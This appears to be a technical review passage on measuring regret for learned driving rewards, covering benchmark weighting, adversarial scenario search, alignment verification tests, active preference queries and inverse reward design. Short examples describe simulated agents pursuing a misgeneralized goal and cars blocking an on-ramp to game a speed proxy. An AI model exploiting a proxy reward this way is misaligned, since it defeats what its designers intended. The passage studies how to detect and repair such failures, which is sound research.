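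Their 500 test environments are also sampled uniformly from the deployment set, which may not match how often each arrangement occurs in real traffic. Designers of driving benchmarks often choose how much each scenario counts. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) evaluates planners on 220 routes, five for each of 44 scenario types, so giving way to an emergency vehicle counts as much as a highway cut-in. With five routes per type, the result of one route changes a type's score by 20 percentage points. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives most of its failure figures for eight autopilots as shares of test cases, which don't measure the chance of failure on the road.

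If frequencies are unknown, the tester can aim for coverage instead. *ScenicRules* (2026) describes each scenario by a list of attributes and chooses a small set so that every scenario is close to one in the set. It adds near-accident scenes to cover rare dangers. This approach is weak for measuring regret because similar scenes can have very different regrets. For example, scenes C and D are similar, but the car with k = 1 drives correctly only in C.

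### Which scenes dominate the mean?

Normalising regret by each environment's range, the gap between its best and worst options, changes which failures count most. Suppose the gap is 0.5 on an empty road, and the car picks the worst option. Beside a lorry the gap is 50, and the car picks an option 10 below the best. The lorry scene counts 20 times as much as the empty road in absolute regret (10 against 0.5), but only a fifth as much in range-normalised regret (0.2 against 1).

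Absolute regret is better for estimating what the passenger loses, while range-normalised regret is better for judging how well the car chooses among its options. A tester who wants a number between 0 and 1 without inflating trivial mistakes can divide the total regret by the total range, here 10.5/50.5, or 0.21.

Easy scenes lower the mean regret under any of these definitions. In scene B, any learned k between 0 and 20 gives zero regret, so each extra copy of B lowers the mean without improving the car. Reporting both how often regret occurs and its average size when it does therefore helps. When scenes are weighted by frequency, the car with k = 1 has regret in 11% of scenes, averaging 0.25 in those scenes, while the car with k = 7 has regret in 4%, averaging 0.67.

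Dilution affects tests of real planners too. *RAD-LAD* (2026) compares a new planner, RAD, with an established one, PDM-Closed. Both drive almost as well as a human on Val14, which is mostly normal driving. On the harder Test14-Hard, PDM-Closed falls about twice as far short of the human as RAD does. *RAD-LAD* attributes the difficulty of these scenes to capabilities that PDM-Closed lacked, not to inherent complexity. A planner with other weaknesses might find other scenes hard.

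In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that five planners on the NAVSIM benchmark mostly failed in different scenes. For each pair of planners, the scenes where both scored zero made up only 17% to 44% of those where at least one did. Sun and colleagues see this as a flaw in the benchmark's score, because a good measure of difficulty should pick out similar scenes for different planners. When people instead judged whether a planner's trajectory added a danger compared with an expert's, the overlap was 73%. Part of that overlap comes from how common such dangers were. They appeared in 65% of one planner's trajectories and 51% of another's, and two planners that failed independently at those rates would overlap by about 40%.

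The cars with k = 1 and k = 7 fail in entirely different scenes because their errors are opposite, so low overlap is not a flaw when measuring regret. A fixed list of hard scenes is therefore a poor substitute for searching for the scenes that a particular learned reward gets wrong. Simple measures of difficulty can also miss these scenes. He and Dragan rate a scene as harder the closer the other cars and cones are, but one of the crashes they show happened on a rather empty road.

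### Searching for the worst environment

An adversarial test searches for the environment with the highest regret. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest it to partly address the limitation their theorem establishes, that good results in one scene guarantee nothing in another. If the search finds the true maximum, no environment in the set can have higher regret, but a search that stops early gives only a lower bound on that maximum.

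*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows how a low mean regret can hide a wrong goal. A simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. If it has learned to go to the corner instead, it still does well in most mazes. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training mazes. Going to the corner then has a mean regret of at most α. Training that accepts any mean regret up to ε may therefore accept this wrong goal whenever α ≤ ε, even if the cheese is almost never in the corner after deployment. But if the worst-case regret is at most ε, the mean is also at most ε no matter how often each of the same mazes appears, because a mean cannot exceed the maximum.

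In two of three simulated tasks, training on randomly sampled mazes failed unless revealing mazes made up about 10% of the total. The third task needed about 1%. The best adversarial method was robust at every positive share tested, down to one in 100,000. It could make edited copies of revealing mazes, and it knew the highest achievable reward in each. When it had to estimate that reward from the best result so far, it did worse than random sampling in one task. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the optimal reward for a driving scenario is rarely available. A tester with a simulated user and a good planner can compute it, which makes adversarial testing of a learned reward easier than adversarial training.

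Targeted search also finds failures in commercial software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a truck's planner in a highway cut-in by adding errors to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 simulations. Two search methods, each trained on 1,000 runs, caused collisions in 94.6% and 3.1% of 300 further runs.

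Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash on the road. The method with the higher rate kept finding similar failures from unlikely errors, while the method with the lower rate found more varied and more probable failures. Braking could not have prevented four of the lower-rate method's nine collisions, and the other five were planner failures. Regret makes a similar distinction automatically, because it is zero if no available trajectory would have been better.

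The failure rate in an adversarial test also depends on how aggressive the adversary is. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) altered scenes so that another vehicle cut in or braked in front of the car, which raised the failure rates of two learned planners by 5 to 15 percentage points. A rival method moved the attacking vehicle a median of 23.7 metres, compared with 9.4, and one of the planners failed in 58% of the scenes that method produced. Adversarial results are therefore useful for finding errors and comparing planners on the same scenes, but turning them into a mean requires separate evidence of how often such scenes occur.

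### Can a short test replace the sample?

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose a kind of driving test for robots, with as few questions as possible. They call a policy π ε-value aligned in an environment if, for every state s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

Here V*(s) is the highest true reward achievable from s, and V^π(s) is the true reward the robot achieves from s. The difference is the absolute regret of starting in s. The limit applies in every state, so a rare state matters as much as a common one.

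To build a test for exact alignment (ε = 0), the tester needs to know the true reward weights. The robot must act optimally for its own reward, which is a weighted sum of the same features. In each state, the tester compares every best action with every worse one and computes the difference in the feature totals they lead to. The tester uses linear programming to remove any comparison that the others imply. The robot passes if its weights give a positive score to all the remaining differences.

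The four-scene example has eight comparisons between the best option and a worse one, but checking two of them is enough. If following scores higher than overtaking in scene A and higher than stopping in scene C, then k must be between 1.6 and 6, and the other six comparisons also hold. A car that passes both checks has zero regret in all four scenes, but it may still fail in scene E, which was not tested.

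The robot can answer by choosing between trajectories, so it doesn't have to reveal its weights. In one small gridworld, two such questions were enough to verify any robot of this kind. If the tester can only observe actions and can't assume that the robot optimises anything, no finite number of observations can prove exact alignment, because a robot acting at random could choose correctly every time by chance.

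Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can cover infinitely many environments. The environments must have the same states and reward for each state, but their actions, dynamics, discount rates and starting states may differ. The tester must know the true reward of every state and be able to build environments with any dynamics. The robot must be optimal for some reward of its own, and each query must return the robot's entire policy.

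The tester rescales the true reward so that the worst state has a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. In both test environments, the robot can either stay in its current state or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. For a state worth 0.6, an aligned robot should stay if p is slightly below 0.6 and gamble if p is slightly above. One environment sets p slightly below each state's value, and the other sets it slightly above. If the robot chooses correctly in every state of both environments, its own rescaled reward for each state must lie between that state's two probabilities.

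The gap on each side is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount. An error of that size at every step changes the total reward of any policy by at most ε/2. Regret is at most the error on the best policy plus the error on the chosen one, so it is at most ε. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the two probabilities for the state worth 0.6 are 0.595 and 0.605.

Counting only two queries understates what the test requires, because each query requires a decision in every state. The test also requires dynamics that could send a car from any position straight to the best or worst state, which is possible only in simulation. Passing proves alignment, but a robot that fails may still be aligned, because small reward errors are sufficient for low regret but not necessary.

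In the Driver simulation, Brown and colleagues tried a more practical version of the test, in which the tester doesn't know the true weights. They asked a simulated user to choose between pairs of trajectories and estimated the weights from the answers. They then removed duplicate and redundant questions, along with those where the estimated difference in reward between the two trajectories was below ε. The remaining questions formed the test, which they ran on sets of reward functions, aiming for about half of each set to be aligned.

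The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions put to the user. Accuracy improved little beyond 50 questions. However, a reward function counted as truly aligned if it agreed with the user on a larger pool of questions, drawn from more than 1,000, whether or not a car planning with it had low regret. Many of those questions may have compared two trajectories that a good planner would never choose, so the test can reject a reward function that makes a car drive well.

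Brown and colleagues ran a pilot study using their own preferences, in which accuracy peaked at 72%. To decide which rewards were truly aligned, they judged whether a trajectory planned with each one seemed reasonable. They acknowledge that this check is unjustified, because a reward that passes it may still fail in states the trajectory never reaches.

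## Which questions to a user lower the regret fastest?

In Brown and colleagues' driving test, a robot that already has a reward answers questions about pairs of trajectories. A user can answer the same kind of question while the car is still learning what the user wants. People tire of comparing trajectories, so the learner gets few answers and has to choose its questions well.

### What one answer does to the belief

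To learn from an answer, the learner needs a model of how people choose. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use the standard one:

P(user picks ξ₁ | w) = exp(R_w(ξ₁)) / [exp(R_w(ξ₁)) + exp(R_w(ξ₂))]

The probability that a user picks one option over the other depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the difference is zero, she picks each half the time. In scene D, following is worth 3.8 more than overtaking to a passenger with k = 2, so she picks following 98% of the time. Doubling her weights would make all her choices more consistent, so in this model the length of her weight vector w* measures how reliably she answers. Real users may err in other ways, which a later section covers.

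After each answer, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(answer | w)

Suppose the learner assigns probability 0.2 to k = 0.5, 0.4 to k = 2 and 0.4 to k = 4. It asks the user to choose between overtaking and following in scene D, and the user picks following. A user with k = 0.5 would pick following only 11% of the time, while a user with k = 2 or k = 4 would almost always pick it. The three probabilities therefore become 0.03, 0.48 and 0.49. With several continuous weights the arithmetic is the same, but the learner uses a few hundred or a few thousand weight vectors sampled from its current probability distribution.

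### Information gain and maximum regret

The information gain of a question is how much its answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the weights:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. H(answer) is large when the learner can't predict the answer, and the subtracted term is large when the user would be unsure how to answer. The best question is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict but the user can give easily.

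Bıyık and colleagues introduced this rule for trajectory choices to replace the 2017 rule of Sadigh and colleagues, which selects the question whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the belief. They proved that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal question under the older rule, though it teaches the learner nothing. Their rule can also account for the burden of asking. The learner subtracts a penalty from each question's gain and stops when no question's gain exceeds its penalty.

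Wilde and colleagues argued in 2020 that uncertainty about the weights is the wrong target, because many different weights produce the same driving. Their maximum-regret rule considers two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, and the trajectories ξ₁ and ξ₂ that are best under each:

score = P(w₁) × P(w₂) × [regret of ξ₁ if w₂ is true + regret of ξ₂ if w₁ is true]

The probabilities come from the current belief. The learner shows the two trajectories with the highest score, so the user's answer counts against a trajectory that could have been a costly mistake. Ellis and colleagues write the rule with absolute regret, which simplifies the bracket. The two regrets are w₂ · (φ(ξ₂) − φ(ξ₁)) and w₁ · (φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)), and their sum is

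(w₁ − w₂) · (φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂))

If two weight vectors lead to the same trajectory, this is zero however far apart they are.

### One selection by hand

In scene D, before the answer, the car assigns probability 0.2 to k = 0.5 and 0.4 each to k = 2 and k = 4. Overtaking is best for k = 0.5, and following is best for the other two values. The car plans with the mean k of 2.5, so it follows. Following has a regret of 2.05 if k = 0.5 and zero otherwise, so the expected regret is 0.2 × 2.05 = 0.41.

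The car will also meet a scene F, with more room. In F, overtaking has progress 10 and closeness 2, and following has progress 6 and closeness 0.5, as before. A passenger with k = 2 would want the car to overtake, and one with k = 4 would want it to follow. Using the mean k, the car overtakes, and its expected regret is 0.4 × 2 = 0.80.

| Question asked in scene D | Information gain (bits) | Maximum-regret score | Expected regret afterwards, scene D | Expected regret afterwards, scene F |
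|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Overtake or follow? | 0.53 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Overtake or stop? | 0.68 | not a candidate | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Follow or stop? | 0.003 | not a candidate | 0.41 | 0.79 |

The maximum regret rule selects the question "overtake or follow?". Its score, 0.2 × 0.4 × (11.6 + 2.05), comes from k = 0.5 and k = 4. Stopping is not the best option for any of the three values of k, so the rule never includes it in a question.

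A learner that chooses questions by information gain asks "overtake or stop?", because the answer distinguishes k = 2 from k = 4. The passenger with k = 2 slightly prefers overtaking to stopping, while the one with k = 4 strongly prefers stopping. But both passengers want the car to follow in scene D, so neither answer changes what the car does there, and the regret stays at 0.41.

In scene F, the ranking of the two questions reverses. The car's best action there depends on whether k is 2 or 4, and the information-gain question cuts the expected regret to 0.09. Choosing questions by maximum regret lowers the loss in the scene where the learner asks, but it may miss information the car needs in another scene. The learner therefore also has to choose which scene to ask in, which the next section covers.

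A learner could also directly compute the expected regret after each possible question and ask the one that lowers it most. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) uses a similar method for a robot that explores remote places and can send its operator only a few images to label. The robot sends the image whose label should most improve its planned path. In simulated missions with limited bandwidth, it collected up to 17% more reward than with the next-best rule for choosing images.

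### An older result with the same lesson

The use of regret to choose questions about a reward function dates back to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012), first presented in 2009. The learner has only an upper and a lower bound on the reward of each action in each state. It picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, a criterion that Lazzati and Metelli later applied to learned rewards. It then asks whether a particular reward is at least b, where b is halfway between that reward's bounds.

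Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about when each unknown reward has an interval of possible values. One halves the widest interval. The other weights each interval's width by how often the current policy, or the policy that could outperform it by the most, takes the action that earns that reward. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the weighted rule brought the largest possible regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. Halving the widest interval shrank the total to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly.

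The learner with the lower regret therefore had much less information about the reward. The user had answered no questions about most state-action pairs, because those pairs didn't affect the decision. The questions can also stop once the largest possible regret falls below a threshold, which is in the same units as the reward. Regan and Boutilier suggested asking users to compare trajectories as a next step, since most people find it hard to judge a bound on a single number.

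### Which rule learned faster in simulation?

Wilde and colleagues compared their rule with information gain in three tasks. They had simulated users answer 10 questions and repeated each run 200 times with random true weights.

In Driver, with four features, the two rules performed about equally by the end. Maximum regret did better between questions 2 and 8, and information gain did slightly better in the last two. Information gain produced weights closer to the user's, but the driving was no better.

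The extended Driver environment adds features such as distance travelled, lateral movement and peak acceleration. Information gain did better than maximum regret at first but improved little after question 6, and its median error in the reward obtained was still about 0.05 at the end. With maximum regret, the mean and median errors were close to zero by question 8.

The gap was widest in the mobile-robot task, which has 19 weights. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. Information gain still had a mean error of about 0.15 after eight questions, although its median was zero.

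The maximum-regret questions were also easier for the simulated user. In Driver, it answered them correctly with a mean probability of 0.94, against 0.84 for information gain. The probabilities were 0.96 and 0.92 in the extended Driver, and 0.99 for both rules in the mobile-robot task. Maximum regret selects trajectories whose rewards differ a lot, and under the choice model a large difference makes a question easy. The result is still a little surprising, since only information gain takes the user's hesitation into account. Real people may not find these questions easier, because two trajectories can differ greatly in reward and still look alike on a screen.

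The learning curves show the regret in the same scene where the learner asked its questions. The worked example suggests that this favours the maximum regret rule. The correlation study in the same paper used new scenes, but its weights were random, so it doesn't show which rule's questions carry over better to new scenes.

### Asking how much better

To learn how strong a preference is, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let the user move a slider between the two trajectories instead of choosing one. Bıyık's 2022 thesis includes this among several kinds of comparison. Without noise, the slider's position is

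ψ = (R_w*(ξ₁) − R_w*(ξ₂)) / (α × largest reward gap between any two trajectories)

cut off at −1 and 1. The number α, between 0 and 1, says how large a difference the user already treats as a strong preference, and the learner has to estimate it along with the weights.

For the passenger with k = 2, the largest gap in scene D is 5, between following and stopping. If α is 1, she moves the slider 3.8/5, or 76%, of the way towards following. A learner that knows α can calculate from this position that k is exactly 2, whereas a plain choice of following shows only that k is above 1.03. For any k above 2.27, the slider would be at its end and the answer would again give only a lower bound on k.

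The 2021 study tested both kinds of answer in a ten-feature version of Driver, with 284 simulated runs per method. The choices included an "about equal" option. Relative reward is one minus the ratio regret.

| Answers and rule | Relative reward after 5 questions | After 10 | After 20 | Alignment after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, information gain | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Choice, maximum regret | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
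| Choice, random questions | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Slider, information gain | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Slider, maximum regret | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Slider, random questions | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Maximum regret has a small lead after five questions but later loses it. When users answer with choices instead of a slider, information gain is slightly ahead after 20 questions. This weakens the 2020 finding that maximum regret does better with more features, but the two studies differ in their features, noise and number of questions, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. The kind of answer seems to matter at least as much as the rule for picking questions, since random questions with a slider ended ahead of carefully chosen questions without one.

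In the low-noise simulations, choosing questions by maximum regret also produced a belief that predicted the user's answers to random new questions worse than a belief learned from random questions did. The maximum-regret questions covered only trajectories that might be best, so the answers gave little information about how the user ranks mediocre ones, a ranking that a planner doesn't need.

The slider had less of an advantage with people than in simulations. In two studies, 18 and 14 participants taught a robot arm to serve a drink. Slider answers predicted participants' other answers better than choices did, but the resulting trajectories did not differ significantly in how well they matched participants' preferences. Participants found choices easier, rating them 4.6 out of 5 for ease in the second study, against 3.6 for the slider. Their answers were also noisier than the simulated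 ones, with a best-fitting noise level of 0.35 instead of 0.1.

### The cost of planning, and a more general rule

Ellis and colleagues object that choosing questions by maximum regret is practical only if the learner can find the best trajectory for any candidate weights. Choosing them by information gain requires no planning, because the learner can select from random pairs of trajectories.

This isn't a serious obstacle for a car with a fast planner. Wilde and colleagues used 200 candidate weight vectors. He and Dragan's planner could handle that many in batches in under two seconds, and the learner can reuse the results for every question in that scene. Coverage may be a bigger problem, because 200 candidates cover a space of ten or more weights thinly, and few remain plausible once the user's answers have narrowed the belief.

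Ellis and colleagues propose a rule in which the designer chooses what the learner should get right. A function f(w, w′) measures how similar two rewards are in the respect that matters. The learner asks the question after which two draws from its updated belief should agree most:

maximise over questions: Σ over answers q of E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

The learner takes the averages over the belief it held before the question, so it doesn't have to sample again for every possible answer. Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f: whether two rewards predict the same choices, how close they are in EPIC distance, and whether they give a set of trajectories similar probabilities. They show that information gain is a special case in which f depends only on how probable the weights are.

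The designer can compute f on trajectories from the place where the robot will work, even if the questions come from somewhere else. In the worked example, this would let a learner that asks in scene D take scene F into account. Ellis and colleagues tested the idea in three transfers:

- from one set of artificial trajectories to another with differently distributed features;
- from one feeding robot's arm to another's;
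- from judging posts in a veterinary forum to judging posts in a philosophy forum.

In each case their rules beat information gain, by up to 85% on measures of agreement in the new domain. These measures covered choices, trajectory probabilities and, for the feeding robot, EPIC distance, but not regret. A designer could set f to minus the regret between two rewards, but would then need a planner for every candidate again.

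*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents another method for learning from an expert's actions. It chooses questions by how much they are expected to reveal about regret, rather than about the whole reward, and is the first method in its setting with a proven bound on regret. Its experiments cover only gridworlds.

Information gain is still the common criterion for choosing questions, and a better starting belief can improve it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations and detects which features the demonstrator neglected. It keeps the learned weights for the other relevant features and treats the neglected ones as unknown, which steers the questions towards them. In simulated robot-arm tasks, this raised the reward obtained after five questions by 13% on average. Telling users which feature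 to attend to also helped in a study with 12 people. But in simulation this advice could backfire after the first few questions, because answers about one feature don't show how to trade it off against the rest.

### Repairing a reward instead of learning one

A designer who has already written a proxy reward may not want to start from nothing. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the proxy and learn a correction:

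repaired reward = proxy reward + correction

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current repaired reward and has the user compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, which may simply imitate a few human drivers. As with maximum regret, one side of each question is something the car would actually do. If the user disagrees with the proxy, the method favours lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising that of the preferred one, because proxies often overrate something.

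Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the method's cumulative regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on average regret per round. The proof assumes a reward that is linear in known features, users who follow the choice model, and states and actions that a computer can list. It also requires the learner to compare the two most informative policies whenever the usual comparison reveals too little.

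The version they tested has no such fallback, so the bound doesn't cover it. They do prove that once its policy stops changing, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy, provided the answers contain no errors and several other conditions hold. Both guarantees apply only to the environment where the learning takes place, so they don't limit the regret on a new road.

One of the four test tasks is a highway merge with a fleet of autonomous cars. The proxy rewards a high average speed, and cars trained on it block the on-ramp to stop other cars from merging and slowing the traffic. With simulated answers, the repaired reward removed most of the loss. But after two rounds the repair method only matched a method that learns a reward from scratch, while it was well ahead in the other three tasks.

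### Which of this has been tried in driving?

Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people 30 trajectory questions each in Driver, half chosen by information gain and half by the older rule. Participants found the information-gain questions easier and preferred the trajectory planned with the reward learned from those questions. The study did not include maximum regret. The driving results for maximum regret come entirely from simulated users, and Wilde and colleagues called for a user study at the end of their 2020 paper.

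More recent driving work also relies on simulation. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) searches directly for a passenger's preferred driving style and scores the search by the regret of the best style tried so far. Starting from a model of human drivers made the search faster and mostly avoided extreme styles. This matters when the passenger must ride through each option instead of watching it on a screen. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses no explicit questions. It assumes that a passenger prefers whichever of two drives had the higher average emotion score, with scores taken from simulated passengers.

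None of these driving studies compares the information gain and maximum regret rules on scenes not used for learning. That comparison would take little effort to run in Driver, and without it there is little basis for saying which rule lowers mean test regret faster.

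## Which environments should the designer be shown?

A learner benefits from choosing its scenes as well as its questions. This also holds when it learns from a reward function written by a designer, because what the learner can infer from her weights depends on which scenes she was watching when she chose them.

### What a proxy reward is evidence of

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the written reward as an observation about the true reward, valid only for the environments the designer had in mind. In its example, a robot's designer expects grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. Her weights work well on grass and dirt, but would work equally well there with a heavy penalty on lava, so they are no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Likewise, a designer who has watched the car only in scene B could write k = 1 or k = 15, because the car overtakes with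 either value.

The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that produce good driving in the scene M they are looking at:

P(proxy w̃ | true weights w*, M) ∝ exp(β × R_w*(ξ_w̃))

Here ξ_w̃ is the trajectory the car drives in M under the proxy, and β says how reliably the designer finds a good proxy. Bayes' rule then gives the belief update:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × exp(β × R_w(ξ_w̃)) / Z(w)

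Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × R_w(ξ)) over the trajectories that the possible proxies would produce. Without it, the update would favour weights that give every trajectory a high reward.

Suppose k is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4, the designer can write any of these values, and β is 1. She looks at scene A and writes k = 2.

| True k | True reward in A (overtake, follow) | Probability of writing k = 2 | Belief afterwards |
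|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 5.5 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 4, 5 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 4 | −2, 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A car that took the proxy literally would assign probability 1 to k = 2. Inverse reward design makes k = 4 slightly more probable than k = 2, because both values make the car follow in A and a designer with k = 4 would have lost more by writing k = 1.

Z(w) takes the most computation because it requires a plan for every proxy the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either approximate it with a sample of proxies or avoid computing it. To avoid it, they treat the proxy as β demonstrations of the driving it produces and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

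### Assisted Reward Design, step by step

He and Dragan apply this update repeatedly and let the learner pick the next scene. Each round has five steps.

1. The designer writes a proxy for the scenes she has seen.
2. The learner updates its belief, which it stores as 500 sampled weight vectors. It scores each vector by how well it explains the proxy, then resamples in proportion to the scores.
3. It draws 64 candidate environments at random from the development set.
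4. For each candidate, it estimates how much the designer's next proxy would reduce its uncertainty about the weights.
5. It shows her the candidate with the largest reduction.

What He and Dragan would like to maximise is the true reward after deployment:

average over deployment environments M, and over w drawn from the final belief, of R_w*(ξ_w)

The best achievable reward in each environment is fixed, so maximising this average is the same as minimising mean absolute test regret. But the learner cannot compute it. It has no access to the deployment environments during design, and it doesn't know w*. The substitute is information gain:

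gain(M) = H(w now) − average of H(w after the designer's proxy for M)

The reasoning is that a learner that has identified w* exactly will have zero regret everywhere. But Regan and Boutilier showed that a learner can have zero regret everywhere without identifying w* exactly, so some of the information may be about weights that never affect the driving. The learner also looks only one round ahead. To save computation, it assumes that the designer's next proxy will equal the true weights, and it tries different weight vectors from its belief as the true ones.

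With the belief from the table above, scenes B and C have a gain of zero, because k = 1, 2 and 4 all lead to the same driving there. Scene D has a gain of 0.14 bits. Scene F has a gain of 0.36 bits, because the car should overtake if k is 1 or 2 and follow if k is 4. The learner would therefore show the designer scene F.

Planning for 500 weight vectors in 64 environments means solving 32,000 planning problems, which takes about three and a half minutes at the planner's batch speed. This is close to the four minutes that He and Dragan report for a whole proposal. The 64 candidates are drawn from 274,000 development environments. If an important kind of scene makes up one in 1,000 of those environments, the chance that it appears among the candidates at least once in nine rounds is only about 44%. He and Dragan suggest searching over the environment's parameters directly instead of sampling.

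When shown a new scene, the designer can write either one reward that works in all the scenes so far (**joint** mode) or a reward for the new scene alone (**independent** mode). Suppose her true k is 2 and she has seen A and F. A joint proxy needs a k between 1.6 and 2.67, whereas an independent proxy for F can have any k below 2.67.

In joint mode, the learner treats each new proxy as independent of the earlier ones, although every proxy has to cover the first scene again. The first scene is therefore counted once per round, which probably makes the belief too confident.

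A proposed scene may also show the designer that a feature is missing. She can add one, but the learner must then recompute its belief from all her earlier proxies with the extra weight included.

### The simulated experiment

He and Dragan tested the method on their merging task with a simulated designer, and tracked the regret of the mean weights over nine rounds. They compared picking the next scene by information gain with picking it at random or by difficulty, with the most crowded scenes first.

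Choosing environments by information gain gave lower regret than either baseline in both modes (p < 0.05). The mean of the belief also had lower regret than the designer's latest proxy, so treating proxies as evidence helped even with the same scenes. The size of the advantage is hard to state because the regret values appear only as curves.

The difficulty baseline probably did badly because very crowded scenes, like scene C, can leave only one sensible choice.

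He and Dragan also measured how revealing each proposed scene was:

ratio = average regret in the proposed environment / average regret over deployment environments

Both averages are over weights drawn from the current belief. A ratio of 1 means the scene exposes no more error than a typical one. Information gain produced the highest ratios, although the rule doesn't use regret to choose scenes.

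Three details limit what the experiment can show.

- **One designer.** All the runs use a single set of true weights. Repetitions vary the random start, not the preference, so the result might not hold for a user who weighs the features differently.
- **Number of repetitions.** The main text gives six random initial environments and the appendix five random seeds. Either number is small.
- **Noise.** The simulated designer has β = 0.1 divided by the number of environments, while the belief update assumes β = 1. In scene D, a designer with k = 2 loses 3.8 if her proxy makes the car overtake. With β = 1, such a proxy is 0.02 times as likely as one that makes the car follow. With β = 0.1, it is 0.68 times as likely.

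He and Dragan added the extra noise because proxies written for several environments otherwise came close to the true reward very quickly. The learner assumes less noise than this, so it gives each proxy far too much weight. This error affects all three ways of picking scenes, so the comparison between them is still reasonably fair, but a learner with the right noise level might have reached a different regret. In a separate study, 14 robotics experts designed rewards for the same task without a known w*.

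### Is one reward per environment easier to write?

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) introduced the independent mode in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* and tested it with people. Thirty participants used sliders to set the reward weights for a robot in a grid world, and 60 did so for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Each participant wrote one reward for all the environments together and a separate reward for each. In the independent condition, Ratner and colleagues multiplied the likelihoods of the separate proxies to get one belief about the true reward, then planned with its mean.

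Across the two tasks, independent design took 51.4% less time on average than joint design and led to 69.8% less regret in held-out environments. Joint rewards are usually taken literally, so part of that advantage could come from the inference rather than from dividing the work. When Ratner and colleagues ran the same kind of inference on the joint rewards, their regret fell, but independent design still did better.

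Ratner and colleagues could compute regret for real people because they fixed the true reward themselves and showed each participant the trajectory it produces. Participants only had to find weights that reproduced that trajectory. This removes the hardest part of a designer's job, deciding how the robot should behave, and the researchers acknowledge that real designers would not be given a target trajectory.

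In further grid-world studies, the method's advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five features. With two features the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five the designer still had to balance everything at once. The merging scenes in He and Dragan always contain two cars and two cones, so independent mode may save their designers less effort than it saved the grid-world participants.

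In another of these studies, Ratner and colleagues counted how many reward functions produce the desired trajectory in each environment. In environments where many do, people finished faster, but the resulting reward had higher regret in new environments. The environments that are quickest to get right therefore tend to be the least informative, and a designer who picks test scenes for convenience will probably pick the wrong ones.

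### Getting more out of a single environment

If the designer has only one environment, the learner can still choose which reward functions to offer her. Mindermann and colleagues do this in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. The learner presents a small set of reward functions, the designer picks the one that produces the best behavior, and the learner applies the update from inverse reward design with Z(w) summed only over that set.

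A designer's choice from a small set of rewards can reveal more than a free choice. In scene A, a perfect designer with k = 2 and one with k = 4 would both write a reward that makes the car follow, so the learner could not distinguish them however often it asked. It can distinguish them by offering only k = 1, which makes the car overtake, and k = 13, which makes it stop. Both designers consider these behaviours worse than following, but they rank them differently. Stopping scores 0 for both, while overtaking scores 4 for the designer with k = 2 and −2 for the one with k = 4, so the first chooses overtaking and the second chooses stopping.

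Mindermann and colleagues computed regret in 100 test environments after each of 20 queries to a simulated designer. Unrestricted inverse reward design did best on the first query because it immediately finds the best behaviour in the training environment. Small sets overtook it after as few as five queries, even when the learner chose the sets at random. Choosing the sets by information gain lowered regret further. Unlike He and Dragan, Mindermann and colleagues used the same β for the simulated designer and the inference, which makes learning easier than it would be with a real person.

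The designer can also tune one or two weights while the learner holds the others fixed. These queries worked even when the true reward contained products of features that the designer's sliders could not express. But no query in a single environment can reveal the weight of a feature which that environment lacks. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that designing the environments is the likely solution.

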